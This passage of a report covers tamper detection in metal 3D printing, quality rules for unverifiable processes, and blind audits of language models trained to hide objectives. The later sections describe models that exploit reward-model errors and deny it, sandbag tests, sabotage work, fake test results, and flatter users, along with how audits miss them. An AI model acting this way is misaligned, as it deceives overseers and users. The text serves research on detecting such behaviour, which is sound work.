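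The choice of algorithm also affected this result. Doyle and colleagues examined the same damaged lattice, and their algorithm wrongly flagged layers in the laser signal. When they combined all three signals, it flagged at most two of the roughly 67 affected layers.

### A compact record of a metal print

A melt-pool monitor can produce millions of readings per layer, which are awkward to store and compare. Sturm (2020), in *Cyber-Physical Security for Additive Manufacturing Systems*, found a way to shrink the record to thousands of numbers. The laser fills in each layer with a series of lines, and the record contains only the number of readings along each line:

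n = f · L / v

The number of readings along a line is fL/v, where f is the number of readings per second, L the length of the line and v the speed of the laser. At 50,000 readings per second, a 10 mm line at 1,000 mm/s gives 500 readings. If the laser moves 50% faster, the count drops to 333. An internal void splits a long line into shorter ones, which makes the sequence of counts jagged. Laser power does not affect the counts, so the record also includes the average brightness of each part in each layer.

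Sturm tested this on a build of 11 metal parts, some normal and some with one deliberate alteration. The record clearly revealed internal voids, a change in the outer shape, and 50% increases in speed or power. It did not reveal 2% decreases. In the example above, a 2% decrease in speed would change the count only from 500 to 510. The build had only one part for each alteration, so the test does not give an error rate. It also does not show where between 2% and 50% detection begins.

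Normal parts also differed unexpectedly. In a second build, the monitor detected that one of three supposedly identical parts had an unplanned difference in its laser path in the first nine layers. Another of the three was noticeably brighter than the others for part of the print, and Sturm could not identify the cause. An inspector who investigated every such difference would spend a lot of time on harmless ones, but ignoring them might mean missing a real change in laser power.

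### When the monitor is compromised

A monitor is usually a computer with sensors attached, and an intruder who can reach the printer may also be able to reach the monitor. *How to ensure bad quality in metal additive manufacturing* (Slaughter, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2017) argues that an attacker who compromises the infrared camera system on a powder bed machine could use it to sabotage parts, and supports this with experiments on selected cases.

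The risk is greater when the monitor can change the print. In open-loop quality control, the camera takes measurements but does not adjust the machine. In closed-loop control, which was still experimental for this purpose in 2017, the machine uses the measurements to correct itself as it prints. False measurements in an open-loop system could lead a manufacturer to accept a bad part or reject a good one. In a closed-loop system, they could also cause the machine to introduce defects into a part that would otherwise have been good.

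Reference data can be false too. Raeker-Jordan (2025), in *Towards Cyber-Physical Security for Additively Manufactured Parts*, points out that monitoring systems typically compare the print with its design files, using equipment connected to the printer or the wider network. An intruder may have altered the files, the equipment or both. If the design file contains a void, a print with that void will match it. Raeker-Jordan concludes that a monitor needs secure access to provably valid reference data and isolation from the network.

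### Monitors cut off from the network

An isolated monitor still needs reference data for each new part. Someone could type the data in, but that is slow and error-prone. A removable drive is quicker but might carry malicious software.

Brandman's thesis proposed sending the data through the print. The plastic printer made a QR code beside the part, and the disconnected monitor scanned the code and compared the contents with its own sensor readings. Sturm adapted the idea to metal. Melted and unmelted powder look too similar for a camera to read a printed code reliably, so the machine traced the code with the laser off, which used no metal. The monitor then reconstructed the code from the mirrors' movements.

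The code contains a hash of the reference data. No two prints give exactly the same readings, so Sturm sorts the readings into ranges before calculating the hash. Small variations then usually leave the hash unchanged, but a reading near the edge of a range can still land in the neighbouring one, and the monitor has to try the alternatives. If each of ten readings could fall into any of nine ranges, there would be 9^10, about 3.5 billion, combinations to try. But a reading close to the corner of its range has only four likely ranges, its own and three neighbours, which cuts the number to 4^10, about a million.

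The manufacturer also adds a secret key before calculating the hash. The monitor holds this key but the printer does not, so an intruder who alters the part would have to produce a matching code without the key.

However, the tested version was not completely independent of the printer. Its photodiodes measured light directly, but it got the laser's position from the controller that moves the mirrors. If an intruder could falsify that controller's output, the monitor would record the wrong path. A production version would need its own way to measure the beam's position.

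Another option is to measure the part as it grows. Sturm and colleagues attached a small vibrating sensor to a steel fixture under a plastic part and tracked how the response changed during the print. This method needs no data from the printer, but it detected an internal defect only once it reached about 54 mm³, or 1.38% of the printed volume. Many of the voids that caused fatigue failures in Wits and colleagues' aluminium specimens were several hundred times smaller. The method might be more sensitive with stiffer materials such as metal, but the experiment did not test this.

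### Correcting defects during the print

Most of these systems raise an alarm and leave the manufacturer to stop the printer and find the cause, which can take weeks. A Rutgers University team has developed a system that tries to keep production going during an attack. *Rutgers Team Develops Dual Digital Twin Approach to Strengthen Cybersecurity in AM* (Steiner, 2026) describes the system's two digital twins, computer models that run alongside the real print.

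One twin detects and corrects errors in the part's shape. In tests on a real printer, it could do this without the original design file or information about how the attacker had changed the part. It uses topology optimisation, which calculates where a part needs material, so it may not have to rely on a file that an intruder could have altered. The other twin detects defects in the printing process and uses reinforcement learning to select a response. It reduced defects even when the disruption was unpredictable.

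This goes further than the monitors above, but it also gives the sensors more influence over the part. If the readings are false, the system could create a defect by correcting one that does not exist, as Slaughter and colleagues warned about thermal cameras. According to Steiner, the Rutgers team plans to address attacks on sensor signals.

### A trusted reference and an independent sensor

All these methods need a reference that comes from a good part. If tampering began before the manufacturer recorded the reference, every later print with the same fault will match it. Destructive tests protect against this, but only if they measure the property that matters. For a part under repeated load, that means fatigue tests on enough copies to allow for the normal scatter in results.

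Monitoring also requires a sensor that responds to the change and that the person who made the change could not control. A printing company that suspects an outside intruder can keep the monitor off its network and measure the laser, the melt pool and the powder separately. An employee with access to the monitor is harder to guard against.

A buyer who distrusts the printing company has a bigger problem, because the company makes the reference prints and owns the sensors. To rely on the results, the buyer would need to send reference parts to a laboratory it chose and install a sensor that the company could not alter. An outside auditor of an AI developer would need similar access, even for a physical measurement such as a data centre's power use.

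## How aerospace and medical rules treat results that inspection cannot verify

Manufacturers dealt with hidden faults long before metal 3D printing. An inspector can't measure a weld's full strength without breaking it, and a laboratory can't test a syringe for sterility without opening it, after which it can't be sold. Quality managers call production steps such as welding and sterilization special processes. The manufacturer first shows that the process gives good results, then keeps it the same and checks that it has not drifted.

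### The rule for special processes

The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, describes a special process as one whose output "cannot be readily or economically validated". The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the standard against which companies seek certification, requires a company to validate, and periodically revalidate, any production process whose output "cannot be verified by subsequent monitoring or measurement". Validating a process means showing with evidence that it consistently gives the planned result.

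The US Food and Drug Administration long had a similar rule for medical devices, which required manufacturers to validate a process if its results "cannot be fully verified by subsequent inspection and test". In February 2026 it replaced most of the regulation containing that rule with ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. ISO 13485 covers output that "cannot be or is not verified", so it also applies to a manufacturer that could inspect its products but doesn't. It omits the word "fully", which was useful for printed metal because an inspector can verify an implant's shape but not its fatigue life. The duty is otherwise much the same, and an implant maker still has to validate its printing process, approve changes to it and decide in advance when to validate it again.

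These rules apply to everything from welding to sterilisation, so they do not list the printer settings that a manufacturer must control. In 2016, Hrabe and colleagues reported that nobody yet used printed metal parts where fatigue or fracture was critical, and that many people at their workshop wanted regulators to help standardise how such parts are qualified. NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021) provides a detailed standard, with minimum requirements for printed parts on crewed spacecraft that a project can adapt with approval. The requirements are strictest for class A parts, whose failure could endanger people or end a mission, and lightest for class C parts.

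### Qualifying a machine and its settings

A manufacturer first defines a material process, which consists of the powder specification, the build process and any later treatment, such as heating. The manufacturer must then qualify that process on each individual machine. If a machine has several lasers, each one must pass separately.

For class A and B parts, the manufacturer prints test pieces, cuts them open and examines at least 6 square centimetres of metal at 50 times magnification. The samples must cover the whole build area, which should reveal problems like the porous discs in the corners of the build plate. They must also include metal printed at the limits of the permitted settings. NASA's examples of unacceptable defects are lack-of-fusion defects, pores over 100 micrometres across and total porosity above 0.25%.

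The manufacturer examines this metal before any heat treatment. A defect can count against the process even if it has no measurable effect on strength, because it may indicate poorly chosen settings or a machine that is not under control.

Most class A parts, and the more critical class B parts, must then go through hot isostatic pressing to close internal voids. The manufacturer also needs strength data that reflect ordinary variation. A mature data set covers at least five powder lots and ten builds, and supplies the reference values for judging later prints.

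Douglas Hofmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory said qualifying one alloy for spacecraft costs about $2 million, according to *Methods for Enhancing Additive Manufacturing Qualification and Certification for Defense Applications* (2025), the National Academies' summary of a May 2024 workshop.

### Freezing the process

A qualified machine can still print a bad part, because shape affects how metal heats and cools. For class A and B parts, the manufacturer prints a trial part with the final build layout, cuts it up and tests it. Specialists in design, materials, production and safety review the results. If the organisation responsible for the part's engineering approves them, the process is fixed, and nobody may add, remove or rearrange anything in the build without that organisation's written approval.

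NASA also prohibits the machine from adjusting the settings during a print, which excludes closed-loop printers unless NASA approves an exception. NASA reasons that a manufacturer using such a printer would have to qualify the algorithm that makes the adjustments as well as the settings.

Freezing the settings does not require disclosing them. A printer's maker may supply them as a locked file with secret values. The qualification record contains the file's name and hash, so an inspector can confirm, without seeing the values, that the current file is the one that passed the tests. This protects the trade secret and still meets the buyer's main need, which is to know that the settings have not changed.

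But a matching hash does not prove that the printer followed the file. Ryan Wicker of the University of Texas at El Paso told the National Academies workshop that each manufacturer's software and hardware plan the laser's path differently, in ways that users can hardly see or control. He wanted a universal build file with no hidden information.

Records must also cover the machine. NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Equipment and Facility Control* (2021), renewed without changes in January 2026, requires a log of each printer's repairs, calibration, service calls and software updates. The log must also include changes to the computers that prepare print files, because a new version of the slicing software can alter a part unexpectedly.

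### Testing specimens from each build

Once production starts, the manufacturer prints witness specimens in every build. For the most critical metal parts, a build judged on its own needs at least six specimens for tensile tests, two for fatigue tests, two for examining the metal's structure and one for chemical analysis. The manufacturer also prints a specimen that runs the full height of the build and keeps it in case something looks wrong. A class C part needs only two tensile specimens.

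A machine with a steady record needs fewer test specimens. A manufacturer with at least 30 results from ten or more recent builds can track strength and elongation on control charts, which show whether a new result falls outside the normal range. It then needs only four tensile specimens per build and no fatigue tests, but it must print a broader set of test pieces at least every 60 days.

Two fatigue specimens can reveal only a large loss of life. Assume that the normal distribution of fatigue lives is already well known, and that the inspector accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real change. The smallest loss that n specimens will reliably reveal is then given by

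(ln r)² = 7.85 · σ² / n

If fatigue life varies as widely as Berez and colleagues found in 17-4 steel, testing two specimens would reliably detect a drop only if it were twelvefold or more. With a more ordinary coefficient of variation of 50%, two specimens would be enough to detect a drop by a factor of about 2.5 or more. Hot isostatic pressing may help by removing some of the pores that cause the scatter. The pull tests also help because they measure elongation.

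The specimens must also resemble the part, which is hard to ensure. David Furrer of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney explained at the National Academies workshop that strength and the likelihood of defects can vary greatly within one complex component, so a simple bar may not represent all of it. Cutting samples from a real component only partly solves the problem, because the engineer still has to choose where to cut. Furrer thought computer models of the process should guide that choice.

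Hofmann gave the workshop NASA's usual answer to this objection, that it never flies parts straight from the printer. Pressing and heat treatment make the metal more uniform, and NASA uses CT scans to look for remaining defects. These steps reduce the difference between specimen and part. But pressing can't close a gap that is open to the surface, because the gas enters it and pushes outward, and the scans have the size limits described earlier.

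### Changes that require new tests

A frozen process sometimes has to change, and NASA sets different requirements for different changes. The main ones for class A and B parts are:

| Change or event | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| New powder specification, build process or heat treatment | Qualify the new combination as a separate material process, unless tests show that a heat-treatment variant gives equivalent metal |
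| Same process on another equivalent machine | Qualify that machine with fewer tests, then print and examine a trial part |
| Maintenance, update or relocation that affects a machine's qualification | Requalify the machine against the original criteria |
| Requalified process no longer meets the original criteria | Print and examine a new trial part |
| New part geometry or support structures | Normally repeat the trial part |
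| New build layout or witness tests | Get NASA's approval for a revised production plan |
| Specimen result outside the control limits | Stop production on that machine, find the cause and decide whether to requalify |

Minor changes may need only partial requalification. If a print pauses unexpectedly or someone makes an unplanned edit to the build file on the machine, the manufacturer must record a nonconformance (a departure from requirements) and decide what to do with the part. It does not automatically have to requalify the whole process.

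Most of these requirements take effect only when someone knows about the change. An engineer who wants thicker layers has to qualify them, but someone who secretly changes them will not request new tests. To detect an undisclosed change, the manufacturer depends on the specimens, file checks and part inspection.

### Deliberate tampering

Witness specimens are least useful for detecting a change confined to one region, such as the few altered layers in Carrion and colleagues' experiment. NASA acknowledges that specimens "cannot necessarily indicate local, transient, or intermittent loss of process control".

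Six specimen bars, each 10 mm across, would cover only about 0.75% of a build plate 250 mm square. A full-height specimen contains metal from every layer, but only at one spot, and the manufacturer may never test it. An accidental fault could affect the specimens as easily as the part, but someone tampering with the build might leave them unchanged.

For this reason, NASA also requires checks on the part itself. Non-destructive testing of a class A part must cover its whole surface and volume. If a crack could grow in service until the part fails, the inspector must show that the method can detect a starting flaw large enough to cause that failure. A clean scan is then much stronger evidence than one with an unknown detection limit. The manufacturer also proof tests most class A and B parts by loading them beyond their expected maximum, typically by 20%. A badly weakened part may break during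 this test even if every specimen was sound, but the test does not directly measure how many lighter loads the part will survive.

The production plan must identify any region of a part that no inspection can reach as a risk that depends on process control alone. For the class A parts that combine high loads with incomplete inspection, the manufacturer must examine one extra complete part for every six that fly. This would probably reveal a fault common to all seven, but if only one were faulty, at random, the chance of picking it would be one in seven.

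Sensors could help with these regions, and NASA encourages manufacturers to use them, but under the 2021 rules even a fully qualified monitor can't replace non-destructive testing. NASA requires inspection because it holds that no available process controls can prevent every kind of printing failure.

Any file that leaves the manufacturer's controlled storage, for example on a portable drive, must have a hash, which helps detect tampering with the file. NASA gives three hash functions as examples: MD5, SHA-2 and SHA-3. MD5 has been unsafe against deliberate forgery for about two decades, but the other two remain sound. No hash would reveal interference with the powder supply, because the print file would be unchanged.

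These measures work best against an outsider or an employee who lacks the authority to approve changes. They are weaker if the manufacturer itself wants to deceive NASA, because a NASA supplier or subcontractor typically approves the changes and writes most of the records. NASA can request the supplier's documents and must attend the review before production of the most critical parts. For a class C part, NASA may receive only a certificate in which the manufacturer declares that the part meets the requirements.

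### The 2021 audit of military printers

Frozen files are of little use if the computers that hold them are easy to break into. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Cybersecurity of Department of Defense Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2021) examined this risk. The audit covered 73 printers and 46 computers at five military sites, where staff made or could make items such as vehicle parts and medical implants.

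Of the 46 computers, 35 did not have an up-to-date operating system, and nobody regularly scanned 32 of them for security weaknesses. Staff did not properly label, track or secure the removable drives used with 18 computers and 27 printers. At one site, a person could open an unprotected computer just by touching the keyboard.

None of the systems had the formal authorisation that the department required before use. Users regarded the printers as tools, like milling or welding machines, and did not think that computer security rules applied to them. Officials also classed the printers as stand-alone, even though some were connected to networks or received files on removable drives.

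The sites did generally control user accounts and physical access, and they corrected the smaller faults quickly. The auditors cut their sample from nine sites to five because of the pandemic and did not choose the sites at random, so the percentages may not apply to the whole department. They assessed computer security and did not test any parts.

The department's chief information officer disagreed that printers needed their own guidance, since existing instructions covered all computer systems. The DoD OIG replied that specific guidance was necessary because the people running the printers had not realised that those instructions applied to printers. The sites agreed to update and scan their computers and to control removable drives. When the audit came out, 13 of its 14 recommendations were still open, and would stay open until the department could prove that it had carried them out.

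### Limits on foreign-linked printers

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, limits the Defense Department's purchases of certain printers linked to foreign countries of concern, including China. The department has reason to care who makes a printer because the maker writes its firmware and may service it for years.

But a printer from an approved company can still run an altered file or receive bad powder. The tampering that Carrion and colleagues tested required no firmware changes. The weaknesses reported in the 2021 audit came from how military sites managed their computers, so buying different printers would not have corrected them.

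## Blind audits of models trained to hide an objective

Researchers who weaken printed metal on purpose can measure how well an inspection works, because they know which specimens they altered. AI researchers do something similar with language models in auditing games. A red team trains a fault into a model and keeps it secret, and a blue team examines the model and reports what is wrong with it. If the organisers give some auditors more access than others, they can also learn how much the weights or the training data help.

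### The objective in the 2025 game

Most later work builds on a game that the AI company Anthropic ran with its Claude 3.5 Haiku model and described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The red team gave the model the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, which its users would not want. Reward models predict human preferences during reinforcement learning, but they make errors, so a model can earn high scores for answers that people would not prefer.

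The red team invented 52 errors of this kind. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The researchers trained the model on documents that presented all 52 errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

The other five served as a test. The finished model exploited those too, along with new errors that the researchers introduced only during testing. The only link between these behaviours was the model's information that reward models score them highly. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had learned the general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

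At first the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score, which would have let the auditors find its objective quickly, so the red team also trained it never to admit this.

### How three of the four teams succeeded

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. They had different levels of access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data, and one team had no training data. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the others with the same cause. Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 behaviours, but the team without training data failed.

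The teams found clues by talking with the model. They collected odd answers, such as a sushi recipe containing chocolate. When asked to rate its own character, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors wrote the opening words of an answer for the model to continue, and the continuation sometimes referred to taking care not to mention reward models. But an odd recipe can have many causes, and the model gave only vague reasons for the chocolate.

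Access to the weights allowed a more systematic search. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The best-performing team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active features, and found one for reward-model biases. The texts that activated it most came from the documents about the 52 errors. One researcher reached this point in 90 minutes.

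The documents describing the biases made up a very small part of the training data, but a team that found them could read the biases there or ask the model for everything it knew about them. Anthropic describes finding these documents as the key breakthrough.

### Unusually revealing training data

Anthropic called access to the data crucial, but advised against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. If data access made no difference and one team failed, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data.

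The data were also more helpful than an auditor could normally expect, because they openly discussed AI models that exploit reward models. The researchers acknowledged that this may have made several techniques work better, including some that did not involve searching the data. A model that has read descriptions of its own objective may be able to describe it more easily than one that has only learned the behavior. Even with an empty prompt, 2.4% of the model's outputs revealed something about the biases.

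Anthropic also checked whether the winning team had needed the sparse autoencoder. An ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the team's prompt found the incriminating ones equally well. The weights were more useful when the auditor started from a symptom. A search for documents similar to the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

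In this game, an honest red team supplied the data. A developer that wanted to conceal the objective could remove the few documents that explained it and hand over the rest, which would look normal. An auditor would then have to confirm that the data were complete before relying on them.

### AI auditors in the same game

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The most important tools were for examining the model's internal activity and searching the training data by meaning. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so it might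 do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that, in those results, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder built from the same data as the model, but failed with one built from data that lacked the incriminating documents. Part of the apparent benefit of access to the weights therefore came from the training data.

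Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, does not need those documents. It consists of two language models. The first receives a snapshot of the audited model's internal activity, a long list of numbers h, and describes it in ordinary text. The second tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − h′‖²

where h′ is the recovered list and the expression is the squared distance between the two. If the text leaves out something important, the second model can't recover it, and the error grows. Both models start as copies of the audited model, so the auditor needs its weights.

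An AI auditor with this tool but no training data discovered the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity at that moment, and found references to known reward-model biases. An auditor without the training data can therefore uncover an objective from the model's weights, though most attempts failed. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so auditors need to confirm them by another method.

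Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents that could search only the pretraining data, which included the incriminating documents, did better than agents that could also search the post-training data. Agents with access to both tended to assume that the problem had arisen in post-training and spent most of their effort there.

### AuditBench

Testing a single model with a single objective cannot show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, four for each of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. All started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, need a particular context.

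Four models learned each behaviour, two from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, one model received a weaker form of training against confessing the behaviour and the other a stronger form.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table gives the average success rate for several sets of tools. The "helper" is another AI model that writes many varied inputs for the audited model.

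| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The model continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | As above, but the auditor writes the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
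| Petri | An automated tester supplies records of its own conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | The tool alters internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and their advantage came from the helper. The same techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used text completion.

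White-box tools did not beat the best black-box ones on any group of models. On the group easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

White-box tools still helped in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentioned specific legislation. The auditing agent found this in one of 16 audits with ordinary chat, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

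The agent sometimes missed the right answer despite having good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might have followed up the same evidence. Far stronger models than the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, were available by late 2026, so the low scores for white-box tools may partly reflect the auditor's limitations.

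The label "black-box" also overstates how accessible the three best tools are. Public chat services generally don't let a customer bypass the chat format or write the start of the model's answer, so an outside auditor may need the developer's cooperation to use these tools, even without asking for the weights.

The type of training made at least as much difference as the choice of tool. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

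Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two groups. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that, before any training against confession, models that had learned from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for those that had learned from conversations. Both results support the caveat about the 2025 game, because its model had also learned from documents that described the behaviour.

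Some planted behaviours may also have been too weak to find reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of 13 AuditBench models against an unaltered Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. Only seven of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a less strict test for their 56 main models, each of which showed its planted behaviour more than the original Llama model did.

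### Tools and prior knowledge

A newer white-box tool now performs roughly as well as the best black-box ones. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor attaches the adapter to an unfamiliar model built from the same base model and asks that model what is unusual about itself.

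An agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the true lead may be very small. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 game. With the adapter, the replica described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two when questioned without it, but it never stated the objective behind them.

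The adapter worked less well when the model used to train it already had the behaviour. In two such tests, the audited model described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter. An auditor who has only the developer's finished model is in the less favourable position, because any hidden behaviour is already present when they train the adapter.

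An auditor's prior knowledge also affects detection. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty when the auditor did not know whom it favoured, and only occasionally detected it when the auditor did.

### Games with unaltered models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the auditing agent always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a normal model. To measure that, organisers have to include some models without a planted behaviour.

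*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit run as a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Of the red team's five models, two underperformed on some tests and three did not. The red team could also give any of the models harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

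The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study test records, question the models and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and labeling all three normal ones as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly. Labeling all five as sandbagging would also have got two right, and labeling all five as normal would have got three right.

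Access to the weights helped but also produced false alarms. Detectors that the blue team had trained on the models' internal activity correctly indicated sandbagging in one model, but the harmless oddities also triggered them.

Further training had a similar drawback. Training on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but some normal models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A company could still use this method to remove possible sandbagging without knowing whether there was any, but an auditor could not use it to determine whether the developer had concealed something.

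Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models, and only one blue team, to estimate error rates reliably. The red team was also trying hard to win. In an easier trial game, where it made only a token effort, black-box methods mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected.

Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's auditing procedure on five models. Three openly sabotaged the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two did not sabotage it. An automated agent first generated about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who normally takes part in Anthropic's audits then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance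 of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

Working alone, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but its summary reports omitted this evidence, and its average scores barely changed. A small void in a metal part is similarly hard to detect from average density because it barely changes the average. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

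Black-box audits can be very effective when a model is simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used 32 models that predict a stroke patient's outcome from 25 clinical variables. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group of patients, and left the other eight unaltered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, seeing only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models (96%).

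When a model has 25 inputs and one output, an auditor can vary the inputs systematically and see how the prediction changes. A language model has too many possible inputs to cover this way. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the three kinds of flaw they had planted, and it found all 24.

However, GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 reports, about 11 per audit, and 60% of these failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not found in the model. An auditor with a high success rate on planted flaws may therefore still report problems in an unaltered model.

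Liu and Yang compared access with and without the weights on two small neural networks. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. Two networks are too few to settle whether having the weights helps, and neither had a planted flaw to find.

### When an audit finds nothing

These games test whether an auditor can find a planted behaviour, and they are easy to score because the red team knows the answer. Someone checking a developer's account of a training run has to establish that the run included no undisclosed change, which is harder. A search that finds nothing is evidence of this only to the extent that it would have found a change if there had been one.

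Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden behaviour, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance that the behaviour is there even though the audit found nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If one model in ten has a behaviour like those in AuditBench, a clean result from the best black-box tool (d = 0.58) lowers the chance that a given model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average d was 0.222, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

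In a real audit, nobody knows d, because researchers can measure it only for behaviours they have thought of and planted. It could be close to zero for backdoors that are provably undetectable by certain tests, or for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. An undisclosed change may also produce no odd behaviour for an auditor to find. If a developer leaves one data source off the declared list, the declaration is false even if the model answers much as it would have without that source.

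## Comparing a new model version with the old one

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what has changed, which is often easier than looking for faults in a single model. Developers compare versions before releasing an update. OpenAI did so in April 2025, with full access to both versions, and still released a model with an obvious fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

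On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

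A modest change in the weighting of reward signals can reverse which answer training favours, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.3 lower on user ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%, the frank answer scores 0.05 higher overall (0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3). If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher.

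Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also checked safety, mainly against malicious users and in high-stakes conversations about subjects such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But the trial measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which is much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up would naturally do well in it.

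Some expert testers who talked with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from users' reactions and OpenAI's monitoring. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

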